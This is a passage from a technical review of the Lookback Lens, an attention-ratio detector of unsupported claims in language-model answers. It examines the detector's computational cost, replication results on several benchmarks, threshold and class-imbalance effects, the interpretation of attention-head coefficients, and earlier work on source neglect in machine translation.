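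Bar-Shalom and colleagues took the simpler approach with their LEMON detector and measured the slowdown. On Llama-2-13B, monitoring made each generation step 6% or 8% slower, depending on the version of the detector. The faster version added 2.6 milliseconds per step, which implies a normal step of a little over 40 milliseconds. The detector's own calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds of that, and the rest was spent extracting the attention weights and updating a graph of the tokens. The Lookback Lens has no graph to update and uses a much simpler classifier, so it should add less delay on the same setup. However, these figures come from a single example, and the gap between the eager and fused implementations may be wider for long documents or when a server handles many users at once.

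Steering the model takes far more computation than monitoring it. To steer it, Chuang and colleagues had the model write eight candidate chunks at a time, usually of eight tokens each, kept the one that the Lookback Lens scored highest, and repeated this until the response was complete. Each response took 20 to 30 seconds with the 7B model and 40 to 60 with the 13B model on the GPUs they used. The classifier took a negligible share of that time, and most of the extra computation goes into writing the seven chunks out of every eight that are discarded.

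### Models without full attention

Llama-2 has full attention in every layer, so each head can give weight to any earlier token. This takes a lot of computation for long texts, and many newer models restrict it. In a layer with sliding-window attention, a head can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. (This window is separate from the detector's eight-token windows.) Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, has five sliding-window layers for every layer with full attention, and in most versions the window is 1,024 tokens.

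Suppose a head in a layer with a 1,024-token sliding window spreads its attention evenly, and 100 generated tokens follow a context of 4,000. The head can attend only to the generated tokens and the last 924 context tokens. Its lookback ratio should be 0.5, as for any even spread, but dividing by all 4,000 context tokens gives 0.19. Dividing by the 924 visible tokens gives 0.5, but the ratio then covers only the end of the prompt, which may hold the question and none of the passage. Once the answer is longer than the window, the head can't attend to any context, and its ratio is 0 whatever the model writes. Matys and colleagues included models with sliding-window attention in their experiments and avoided the problem by limiting the context to 4,096 tokens, which doesn't help someone who wants to check answers about long reports.

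Sparse attention limits which earlier tokens a head may use. In DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from 2025, a small additional component scores the earlier tokens and passes on the top 2,048. The rest get a weight of zero. The lookback ratio can still be computed, but a low value can now mean either that the selection left out most of the passage or that the head gave little weight to the parts it received.

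Linear attention and other recurrent layers have no softmax weights, so a detector can't calculate a lookback ratio for them. They compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, which they update with each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, has three such layers for every layer with full attention, so a detector can use only the heads in 12 of its 48 layers. A classifier could train on those heads alone, but passage content can also reach the answer through the other 36 layers, which the ratios don't measure.

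In some designs no layer has full attention. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* studies SWAX, a model that combines sliding-window attention with xLSTM, a type of recurrent layer. Lengthening the attention window made the model worse at handling long contexts, because a short window forces it to learn to use its recurrent memory. Text from before the window affects the answer only through that memory, so the detector has no attention weights to average for most of a long passage.

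## How well it detects unsupported text

Chuang and colleagues tested the Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to questions and its summaries of news articles. They trained one classifier on each task, then tested it on held-out data from that task and, without retraining, on the other task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the model's hidden states. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100. The hidden states come from layer 28, which is close to the layers that earlier research had found best for detecting errors.

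| Trained on → tested on | Spans: Lookback Lens | Spans: hidden states | Windows: Lookback Lens | Windows: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 91.2 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 97.3 |
| Summaries → summaries | 88.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 95.2 |
| Questions → summaries | 85.3 | 83.6 | 66.1 | 57.7 |
| Summaries → questions | 82.0 | 84.7 | 66.0 | 58.8 |

Chuang and colleagues concluded that lookback ratios are as effective as a richer detector that uses the entire hidden states. Their results support this for predefined spans, where each detector leads in two of the four rows. But a deployed detector has to work on windows, where the hidden-state detector leads by about 10 points on the task it was trained on and the Lookback Lens leads by 7 to 8 points on the other task. Taken at face value, these scores favour hidden states when labelled examples of the exact task are available, and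 the Lookback Lens otherwise. All the scores come from single runs, so a gap of a point or two may be noise.

The Lookback Lens's lead on a new task doesn't seem to depend on a poor choice of layer. Chuang and colleagues also tried three other layers, four layers joined together, averages and maxima over all 32 layers, and the outputs of the attention blocks. None of these scored above 60.7 on windows from the other task.

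The Lookback Lens paper also compares the detector with an entailment model from the company Vectara, which judges whether one text follows from another. The entailment model was trained on roughly 731,000 examples but scored lower in every case than a Lookback Lens trained on one task and tested on the other. On spans it scored 76.6 for summaries and 58.6 for answers, and on windows 57.1 and 61.8. The window comparison is a little unfair to it, because entailment models are meant to judge complete statements and a window may contain only a fragment, such as "in 1974 and cost £2 million".

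If the scores of supported and unsupported windows formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 66 would catch about 24% of unsupported windows at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. Under the same assumption, the AUROC of 85 for spans would mean catching about 57% of unsupported spans while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones.

### Transfer to another model

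Chuang and colleagues also applied the 7B model's classifiers to Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose heads have no obvious counterparts in the smaller model. They ran both models on the same text, fitted a linear regression to predict each of the 7B model's ratios from all 1,600 of the 13B model's, and gave the predicted ratios to the 7B model's classifiers. This requires measurements from both models but no new labels. On spans, the transferred classifiers scored 73.5 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 78.2 when trained on summaries and tested on questions. Classifiers trained on the 13B model's own ratios scored 84.0 and 84.3. When training and testing both used questions, the transferred classifier scored 80.6 and the 13B model's own scored 93.3. On windows, the transferred classifiers scored between 58.8 and 62.4, less than two points below the 13B model's own classifiers, which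 also scored low.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran a harder test on six models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They trained the Lookback Lens on labelled responses from five of the models and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each model. When heads were matched only by their position in the network, the average AUROC was 51.5, almost chance. Rearranging the heads into a common order raised it to 57.1, still below the 59.8 from using the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but for the same hallucinated token, the ratios at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. Transferring the detector between models therefore requires some mapping between heads, and the fairly good result from 7B to 13B may also be partly due to both models being versions of Llama 2.

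### A stricter test on the same answers

The high window scores within a task came from two-fold validation, which may have put near-copies of the same window into both halves. Chuang and colleagues' experiment with the 13B model gives some reason to suspect this. For the classifier that scored 93.3 on spans, they trained on 2,499 questions from a separate part of Natural Questions and tested on the usual ones, so no response could contribute windows to both sides. That classifier scored only 63.7 on windows, whereas the 7B classifier scored 87.1 in two-fold validation. The 13B model was also given answers generated by the 7B model, and the training questions apparently came with only the relevant document, without the two irrelevant ones. But neither difference seems to have lowered the span score, which was slightly higher than the 7B model's 91.2.

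Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, ran a cleaner test. They took Chuang and colleagues' responses and labels but split them so that the training, validation and test parts shared no text, which they describe as a departure from the original split. They also judged single tokens instead of windows. The results for training and testing on the same task were:

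| Detector | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| Lookback Lens, with tuned penalty | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

In the retest, the hidden-state classifier no longer has its 10-point lead over the Lookback Lens. Both detectors were likely to score lower because a single token is harder to judge than a window, but the hidden-state classifier lost much more. On questions, the layer 28 classifier fell from 97.3 to 71.6, while the Lookback Lens fell from 87.1 to 70.8. Leakage in the original test would explain the larger drop. The retest gives more support than the original window results to the claim that the ratios match a richer detector, though both detectors now score close to 70.

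The tuned Lookback Lens did better than the layer 24 detector on a new task in only one direction. It scored 68.6 to layer 24's 63.4 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, but 62.0 to 63.8 when trained on summaries and tested on questions.

Frasca and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of tokens that are unsupported. A baseline that used only token probabilities did no better than chance on the questions and scored 16.2 out of 100, so about 16% of the tokens were probably unsupported. The Lookback Lens scored 31.0, which means its flags were right about twice as often as random ones, but more than two thirds of them were still wrong on average.

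### A new prompt and new labels

Matys and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight-token windows with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using their own prompt and labels. They tested both the Lookback Lens classifiers that Chuang and colleagues had released and new ones they trained themselves, using the original script on responses to their own prompt. They also trained hidden-state classifiers. HotpotQA is a set of questions, while XSum and CNN/DM are sets of news articles.

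| Trained on | Tested on | Released Lookback Lens | Retrained Lookback Lens | Hidden states, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | HotpotQA | 55.4 | 75.2 | 72.7 |
| Questions | XSum | 66.6 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Questions | CNN/DM | 63.5 | 68.1 | 62.3 |
| Summaries | XSum | 72.2 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries | HotpotQA | 50.6 | 52.3 | 70.4 |
| Summaries | Natural Questions | 50.6 | 52.1 | 61.1 |

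The original result holds up well when the detector is trained on questions and tested on summaries. Chuang and colleagues reported 66.1, and the retrained classifier scored 64.3 on one set of summaries and 68.1 on the other. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, the detector was close to chance, whereas Chuang and colleagues reported 66.0. The hidden-state classifier reached 70.4 and 61.1 on the questions, so they were possible to judge. In this direction, the hidden states carry over to a new task better, which is the opposite of what Chuang and colleagues found.

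The change of prompt explains some of these low scores but probably not the lowest ones. The released question classifier scored only 55.4 on HotpotQA, and retraining with the new prompt raised that to 75.2. Retraining the classifiers trained on summaries hardly improved their scores on questions, even though training and testing now used the same team's prompts. The released summary classifier also did well on XSum with the unfamiliar prompt.

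A prompt for summarizing differs from a prompt for answering a question, even when the same team writes both. Matys and colleagues suspect that counting the whole prompt as context makes it harder for a detector to transfer between tasks. In their data, a detector that uses only attention to the passage scored 72.4 and 66.0 when trained on summaries and tested on questions. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because that detector also sums the attention weights instead of taking a ratio, and differs in several other ways.

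The labels may have contributed too, because GPT-4o accepted a smaller share of Llama-2's answers in this project than in Chuang and colleagues'. But Frasca and colleagues kept the original labels and also found that transfer was weaker from summaries to questions (62.0) than from questions to summaries (68.6). The nearly equal transfer scores in the 2024 paper look like the exception.

### Why the scores on RAGTruth are close to zero

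The worst results come from Ogasa and Arase (2025), who tested the method on RAGTruth in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news, and describing local businesses from structured data (data-to-text). Some of the models that wrote the responses are closed, so Ogasa and Arase fed every response through a separate reader model and computed the ratios from its attention. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as readers and trained the classifiers with Chuang and colleagues' code. The F1 scores below are for single tokens, based on eight-token windows.

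| Task | Average context, in tokens | Unsupported tokens in test set | F1, Llama reader | F1, Qwen reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 5.0% | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Data-to-text | 788 | 4.1% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Summaries | 723 | 2.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Windows of one token did no better. Ogasa and Arase fine-tuned the Llama reader to mark the errors directly, and it scored 59.7, 50.4 and 41.6 on the same three tasks, so the errors were detectable.

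Ogasa and Arase inspected the predictions and found that the Lookback Lens had learned to label almost everything as supported. On questions with the Llama reader, 54.3% of the tokens it flagged were unsupported, about eleven times the 5.0% expected from random flagging. But it flagged so few tokens that it found only 12.6% of the unsupported ones.

A logistic regression trained with equal weight on every example almost never predicts a rare class from weak evidence, because its probability estimates reflect how often each class occurs. If 5% of tokens are unsupported, the odds are 19 to 1 against any given token being unsupported, and the lookback ratios have to shift those odds more than nineteenfold before the estimated probability passes 0.5.

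F1 can be misleading here because it depends on the threshold. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 73, its scores again form two equal bell curves, and 5% of tokens are unsupported. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would find about 0.15% of the unsupported tokens and have an F1 of 0.3 out of 100. With a threshold of 0.05, it would find 67% of them, fewer than 10% of its flags would be correct, and F1 would be 17. The AUROC would still be 73 because the ranking of the tokens doesn't change. An F1 near zero is therefore compatible with the AUROCs that Frasca and colleagues measured, if Ogasa and Arase left the threshold at its default, as they presumably did.

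Giving the rare class more weight in training has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Chuang and colleagues don't mention doing this, but they needed it less because steering a model's writing only requires ranking the candidates well. A tool that underlines doubtful claims for a reader also needs a threshold to decide which claims to underline.

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, provides a useful check because he also used separate reader models on RAGTruth, but gave errors extra weight in proportion to their rarity. He tested only responses by open models. A logistic regression on lookback ratios had an AUROC of 69.9 and an F1 of 19.4 with the small model TinyLlama as the reader, and 72.6 and 20.4 with Qwen3-14B. These results are quite close to those in the worked example and far from zero. The test isn't an exact replication,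 since he used only 128 ratios per token from TinyLlama and 160 from Qwen3-14B, far fewer than the number of heads in either model. He also pooled the three tasks, which can raise AUROC if a classifier can distinguish a task with many errors from one with few.

The comparison still makes rarity the most likely reason for the collapse, and it counts against the use of a reader model as an explanation. Scores around 70 with a reader are no worse than those Frasca and colleagues got from Llama-2's attention while it processed its own answers. Chuang and colleagues may still be right that a model's own text is better for this purpose, but none of these studies compared the two arrangements on the same responses, which would be necessary to measure any loss from using a reader.

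Ogasa and Arase suggest that the Lookback Lens has trouble with longer contexts, because it scored worst on the two tasks with the most context. Those two tasks also have the lowest share of unsupported tokens, and summaries, where the detector found nothing, have the lowest of the three. This makes it hard to tell whether the low scores come from long contexts or from the rarity of unsupported tokens. Long contexts do make detection harder in general. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five other detectors and found that F1 was 9 to 23 points lower on contexts of more than 5,000 characters than on short ones. It did not test the Lookback Lens, so we can only guess how much of this would apply to a lookback ratio.

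When Itkin replaced the logistic regression with a small recurrent network that reads the whole response in both directions, the same ratios gave AUROCs of 82.2 and 83.8. Unsupported tokens come in runs. In RAGTruth, the token after an unsupported one is also unsupported 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the token after a supported one. A classifier that judges each token separately can't use this pattern. Some of the Lookback Lens's weakness therefore comes from its classifier rather than the ratios, although Matys and colleagues tried recurrent networks early in their project and dropped them because they performed poorly.

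### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from text written by 2023 models. Matys and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2, but they left the Lookback Lens out of those comparisons because its code was hard to adapt to models other than Llama-2. In the RAGTruth experiments, the newer models only read the text and did not write it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the detector on text by newer models, with AUROCs of 54.3 for Qwen2.5-3B and 50.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, but without training their classifiers on labelled examples from the model being tested. None of these studies trains the Lookback Lens on a newer model's own answers and then tests it on other answers from that model, which is how its inventors meant it to be used.

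Even if the ratios are just as informative in a newer model, the detector becomes less useful as errors become rarer. With the worked example's AUROC of 73 and a threshold that catches two thirds of the errors, almost 10% of flags are correct when 5% of tokens are unsupported. When 1% are unsupported, only 2% of flags are correct, so a reader would have to check about fifty flagged tokens to find one unsupported token.

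## Which attention heads carry the signal

In the Lookback Lens, the estimated probability of support rises when a head with a positive coefficient attends more to the context, or when a head with a negative coefficient attends more to the model's own text. Chuang and colleagues call these positive and negative heads.

Positive heads fit the detector's basic idea. Negative heads are odder, because more attention to the passage from these heads makes the model's output seem less trustworthy. They may serve a useful function of their own, or their negative signs may be a by-product of how regression handles overlapping measurements.

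### How many heads the detector needs

Chuang and colleagues retrained the classifier on subsets of Llama-2-7B-Chat's heads and tested each version on the other task, using predefined spans. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Heads used | Number | Questions → summaries | Summaries → questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Largest coefficients of either sign | 100 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
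| Largest coefficients of either sign | 10 | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| Most positive | 100 | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| Most negative | 100 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Layers 1–4 | 128 | 69.6 | 64.0 |
| Layers 13–16 | 128 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| Layers 17–20 | 128 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| Layers 29–32 | 128 | 66.4 | 71.4 |

The detector needs all the attention heads to reach its best scores, which fits the conclusion in Lookback Lens that predictive power is not concentrated in a few heads or layers. But a tenth of the heads gets within 2.5 points of those scores, and ten heads get within three points when the detector learns from summaries. The middle layers also matter much more than the last ones, at least for judging summaries, where the gap is about 15 points.

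The experiment has no baseline of 100 randomly chosen heads to compare with the 100 heads with the largest coefficients, so it is hard to tell how much selecting by coefficient helped. The heads in layers 13–16 score almost as well, although they were chosen without using coefficients.

The classifier gains more from combining heads with positive and negative coefficients than from adding heads of one sign. With the 50 heads whose coefficients are largest in magnitude, it scores 82.3 on summaries, well above its score with 100 heads of one sign. Chuang and colleagues took this to imply that both kinds of head are critical for a model to write factual responses. But they removed heads only from the classifier and left Llama-2 intact, so the result shows only that the classifier needs both kinds of head to do well.

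### An invented phrase and a conjecture

Chuang and colleagues plotted the lookback ratios of the ten heads with the most positive coefficients and the ten with the most negative while Llama-2 answered one question. The answer contained an invented phrase, "and in Germany in the 14th century". During that phrase, the positive heads had lower ratios, most clearly the head with the largest coefficient, and the negative heads had slightly higher ones.

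They conjectured that positive heads ground the answer in the context, while negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself and so should attend to the generated text. They left testing this to future work.

The plot gives it little support, partly because the plot shows only one phrase. Also, a span gets a low score when its ratios are low in positive heads, high in negative heads, or both, so any phrase the classifier catches will tend to produce a similar picture, whatever the heads do in the model.

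### Why a head's sign can mislead

Matys and colleagues found high multicollinearity among heads, meaning that the measurements from some heads largely predict those from others. They used their own attention features, but lookback ratios from different heads are likely to be correlated too, because they share causes such as the length of the answer so far.

When measurements overlap, a coefficient reflects what a head adds to the others, and its sign can be the opposite of the head's own relation to support. Suppose that two heads have these ratios for four spans:

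| Span | Head A | Head B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, unsupported | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Early, supported | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Late, unsupported | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Late, supported | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Both heads have higher lookback ratios when the text is supported. A's average ratio is 0.55 for supported spans and 0.35 for unsupported ones, and B's averages are 0.40 and 0.35. Both ratios also rise by 0.30 late in the answer, whether or not the text is supported. This shared rise gives the two heads a correlation of 0.91. It also makes each head a poor detector on its own, because the late unsupported span has a higher ratio than the early supported one.

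Subtracting B from A cancels the rise. With coefficients of 40 for A and −40 for B and a constant of −3, the total is 3 for both supported spans and −3 for both unsupported ones, which gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. A logistic regression will find similar weights if it has enough examples like these to outweigh the penalty on large coefficients. B then counts as a negative head even though it attends more to the context when the text is supported. B is useful to the detector because it measures position, whether or not it contributes to consistency.

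In the example, as in the ablations, the two heads together do better (AUROC 1) than either head alone (0.75), so the advantage of mixing signs is not evidence for the conjecture. The score of 74.4 for negative heads alone is not evidence for it either, because retraining on a subset of heads lets the coefficients change sign. In the example, a classifier trained on head B alone would give it a positive coefficient.

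Matys and colleagues ran a fairer test by examining each head separately for two of their features, one of which is the attention mass on the passage. For each head, they used Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two groups that may differ in spread, to check whether the feature was higher in supported text. It was higher in most heads for most of their models and datasets, and in almost all heads for some datasets. If lookback ratios behave the same way, few heads attend more to the model's own text when that text is supported, and many negative signs must come from overlap.

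It is uncertain whether the ratios behave that way. The mass on the passage tends to shrink as an answer grows, while the lookback ratio rises if the division of attention between the context and the answer stays fixed. If errors are more common late in answers, they will have lower mass simply because of their position, and their ratio may be higher. A t-test also assumes independent examples, so it would overstate the evidence if applied to overlapping windows.

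Matys and colleagues made the comparison to find out why their detector worked so well when they kept only heads with positive coefficients. They label hallucinated text 1, the reverse of the Lookback Lens's labeling, so a positive coefficient should mean that more attention to the passage is evidence of an error. Unless they swapped the labels when they fitted the classifier, the coefficients they kept point the opposite way from most heads' means, much as head B's does.

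### Heads that watch the previous word

A negative sign may be justified for some heads even when each is considered alone. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. One head in layer 29 gave the preceding token a fairly high attention weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

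They then compared the model's ten best and ten worst answers to questions of this kind. Selected heads gave the preceding token more weight in the good answers, but averaging over all heads mostly hid the difference. The weights differed mainly on the two nearest tokens and hardly at all on tokens three to six places back. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* is consistent with this, since its detector worked best when it used attention to only the last one to five tokens.

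A drop like the one at "falcon" can raise the lookback ratio. Suppose 20 generated tokens follow a 400-token context, and a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the context and 0.6 on the latest token, which gives a ratio of 0.02. If 0.4 moves from the latest token to the context, the ratio rises to 0.10, and a classifier that treats the increase as a warning would be correct. If the 0.4 moves to other generated tokens instead, the ratio stays the same.

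Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that attention to the previous token supports local continuity, and that a hallucinating model relies more on general expectations about what comes next. This is close to the conjecture about negative heads. But their questions came without a passage, so the errors were false statements rather than unsupported ones. Their argument is also based on attention patterns, not on the effect of switching the heads off, and they did not check whether these heads have negative coefficients in a Lookback Lens. The conjecture may well be true of some heads, but a negative coefficient isn't enough to identify them.

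### How many heads are redundant

Because heads overlap, a detector can also drop many of them without losing much information. Matys and colleagues objected that the original ablation had tried only about 1%, 5% and 10% of the heads, and only on predefined spans. They tested larger shares on eight-token windows, using their own features. The best results usually needed about half of the heads or more, though 10–20% was enough for some tasks.

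Detectors sometimes scored higher with fewer heads. When their Llama-2 detector was trained on questions, it scored 58.2 on XSum summaries with all heads and 67.0 with 48% of them. When it was trained on summaries, reducing the heads to 46% lowered its score on HotpotQA from 72.2 to 69.2. They reported the selection methods that did best on the test sets, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

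Removing the heads with the largest coefficients can leave a detector no less accurate. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) trained a logistic regression to predict whether answers to trivia questions were correct from how far each head's attention departs from an even spread. Removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients raised the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872. Of the layer groups, removing the middle layers lowered it the most, but only to 0.844. The remaining heads evidently carried much the same information, at least for this feature and for questions asked without a passage.

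*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* concludes that a small subset of heads carries most of the signal. It ranks the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B by how much the distributions of their lookback-type ratios differ between correct and incorrect answers. The differences are large for a few heads and small for many others. Keeping only the heads that account for 85% of the total difference preserved the detector's performance.

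This disagrees with Chuang and colleagues less than it seems to, because a model can have both a few strong heads and a lot of redundancy. Ranking heads one at a time shows how informative each is alone, so near-duplicates can all rank highly. Head B in the example would rank low because its averages differ by only 0.05, yet removing it would ruin the classifier. The tasks differ as well, since these questions also came without a passage.

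### Positive heads and retrieval heads

Other research has identified heads that fetch information from the context, and these are natural candidates for positive heads. *DeCoRe* (2024) describes the standard test for retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues introduced the same year. They insert an answer, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and ask the model a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if its largest attention weight is on that token in the needle when the model writes it. The head's retrieval score is

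$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head *h* copies. A head that copies four tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.4. Such a head should have a high lookback ratio when the model copies "1974" from the passage about the footbridge, and probably a lower one when the model invents a price and there is nothing to copy.

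Retrieval heads, unlike a detector's coefficients, are supported by experiments that interfere with the model. *HeadMem* (2026) identified heads that look up the question's words in the context. Masking the top 64 in a Llama model with 1,024 heads cut its score on a long-context retrieval test from 82.5 to 7.1, while masking 64 random heads left a median score of 48.2. In Llama and Mistral, these heads also tended to behave like induction heads, which are copying heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it.

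How much retrieval heads and positive heads overlap depends partly on how retrieval heads are defined. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) applied two scoring methods to the same models. Of the heads that at least one method selected, both methods selected only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in OLMo. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) chose heads for their ability to rank documents by relevance. In Llama-3.1 8B, none of its top eight heads was among the top eight from the needle test.

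*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. They measured how weakly attention ties an answer to its prompt and looked for heads in which hallucinated answers had weaker ties. Three heads in Llama-2-7B and four in Mistral-7B stood out on every dataset they compared. Some of the heads they identified are associated with copying, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' work. However, a strong link between two answer tokens also strengthens the tie in this measure, so it doesn't isolate attention to the context as the lookback ratio tries to.

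None of these studies compares retrieval scores with the Lookback Lens's coefficients. Anyone could do this for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because the trained classifiers are public. Comparing retrieval scores with each head's separate correlation with support would be better, since a retrieval head that overlaps with others could have a small or even negative coefficient.

### The same head number in another model

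Bar-Shalom and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04 between the lookback ratios of heads at matching positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They compared the ratios at the token "Sunday" in the two models' descriptions of The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara. Both models wrote that the restaurant was open from Monday to Sunday, although the supplied record lists it as closed on Mondays. At that token, the ratio for head 13 in layer 30 was near the maximum in Llama-2 and near zero in Mistral.

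A result from one token could be due to chance, so they repeated the comparison for 104 words that both models had hallucinated in answers to the same prompts. The correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, would not change the layer's output, so training gives no reason for a particular role to end up at head 13 rather than head 5. Layers have a meaningful order, because each works on the output of the one before, but a role can appear at different depths in different models.

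## Why attention leaving the passage might predict unsupported claims

Chuang and colleagues chose attention because they thought people could interpret it more easily than other internal measurements, as a record of how much weight the context gets. They presented its link with hallucination as a hypothesis and did not spell out why it should hold. The reasoning is probably something like this:

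1. Content from the passage can reach a new token only through attention.
2. When the heads attend mainly to the model's own text, the next token depends more on that text and on parametric knowledge.
3. Tokens that depend on the model's own text and on parametric knowledge are less often supported.

If so, unsupported claims should be more common where lookback ratios are low. In the answer about the Ellerby footbridge, heads would attend to the passage as the model writes "1974". As it writes "£2 million", they would attend to "and cost", and the feed-forward layers would supply a price. (Negative heads don't fit this account, though many of their signs may only reflect overlap between heads.)

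### Neglect of the source in machine translation

Researchers first studied this idea in machine translation, where the source sentence corresponds to the passage and the translation so far to the answer. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that translation systems sometimes produce text unconnected to the source, and that these hallucinations come with recognizable patterns in the attention weights. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) describes early examples in which almost all the attention on the source went to tokens that carry little information, such as punctuation.

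Voita and colleagues measured the source's influence with layerwise relevance propagation, which starts from the predicted token's score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, until the whole score is assigned to individual tokens. The shares of the source and of the translation so far therefore add up to 1.

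In an English–French model, the source's share fell as a translation grew longer, even when nothing had gone wrong. It fell much further when Voita and colleagues replaced the translation so far with unrelated French text, and even a single random token caused a large drop.

Voita and colleagues connect this with exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In ordinary training, the model continues only correct translations, which does little to discourage it from relying on the text before it. In use, it continues its own output, including any mistakes. They also tested a model that had been scored on its own translations during training. After a random prefix, that model relied on the source more than the others did. Earlier research had found that the same kind of training reduces hallucinations.

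*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a similar result using a different measure of influence. In its experiment, adding a placeholder for an unknown word to the translation so far made a model hallucinate, and the model then largely ignored the source.

In both experiments, researchers had altered the partial translation, which may have caused the model to neglect the source. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues instead altered the source by misspelling words, capitalizing them or adding a token at the start. They collected 2,200 cases in which a good Chinese translation turned into an unrelated one. The source's share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinated translations than in the good ones. They concluded that the neglect hypothesis doesn't hold for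 hallucinations the model generates itself. A better sign of hallucination was that the model kept drawing on the same source tokens from one step to the next.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) had better results for the neglect hypothesis in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, using errors that arose without tampering. Their 3,415 annotated German–English translations came from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), which had criticized earlier research for relying on artificial settings. A low source share identified translations fully detached from the source with an AUROC of 98.7, compared with 93.5 for the probability the model gave its own output. For all hallucinations, including partly detached translations, the scores were 84.9 and 83.0. Translations with lesser errors had much the same source shares as correct ones.

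The two studies used different languages, measures of influence and triggers for the errors, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Even the favourable result applies only partly to contextual hallucinations, because one invented price in an otherwise sound answer is more like the lesser errors than a fully detached translation. Dale and colleagues suspect that they miss small errors because they average the source's share over the whole translation. The Lookback Lens has less of this problem because its windows usually cover only eight tokens.

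### Passage content can arrive through the answer

In a standard transformer, only attention moves content between positions, so the passage can influence a new token only if some head attends to the passage at some point. This can happen at an earlier step, with the content then reaching the new token through attention to the answer so far. The lookback ratio counts attention to the answer as attention away from the passage.

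Passage content can reach a head indirectly, through the vectors at earlier answer positions. While the model processed "1974", heads in the lower layers may have added passage content to the vector at that position. A head in a higher layer that later attends to "1974" picks up some of this content. Suppose that 80% of the content in the answer tokens' vectors comes from the context, and that a higher head puts 0.3 of its attention on the context and 0.7 on the answer. Including the relayed content, the context supplies 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 of what the head collects. This calculation is rough because it assumes that all vectors are equally large and that nothing is lost on the way.

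The model can also copy content from the answer it has written so far. Suppose the answer continues, "Before 1974, people crossed by ferry." The passage supports this second "1974", but the model may have copied it from the first one in its answer. If the answer instead continues, "The £2 million bridge replaced a ferry," the model may have copied the price from its answer too. The copying head's ratio could be equally low in both cases, although the passage supports only the date.

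Relevance propagation traces influence back through every layer, so it would count content relayed through vectors as coming from the source, but not a date copied from the answer. The studies by Voita and colleagues and Xu and colleagues therefore measured something broader than the lookback ratio, and a finding about one measure may not hold for the other.

Passage content can lose information when it reaches a new token indirectly, through earlier tokens of the answer. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) describe how content from many tokens can pass through a single token. Compressing it into one vector loses detail, and the rest can disappear if later tokens attend mostly to themselves. On this view, attending to the answer is a less reliable way to get passage content than attending to the passage itself, so the original argument would still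 be partly right.

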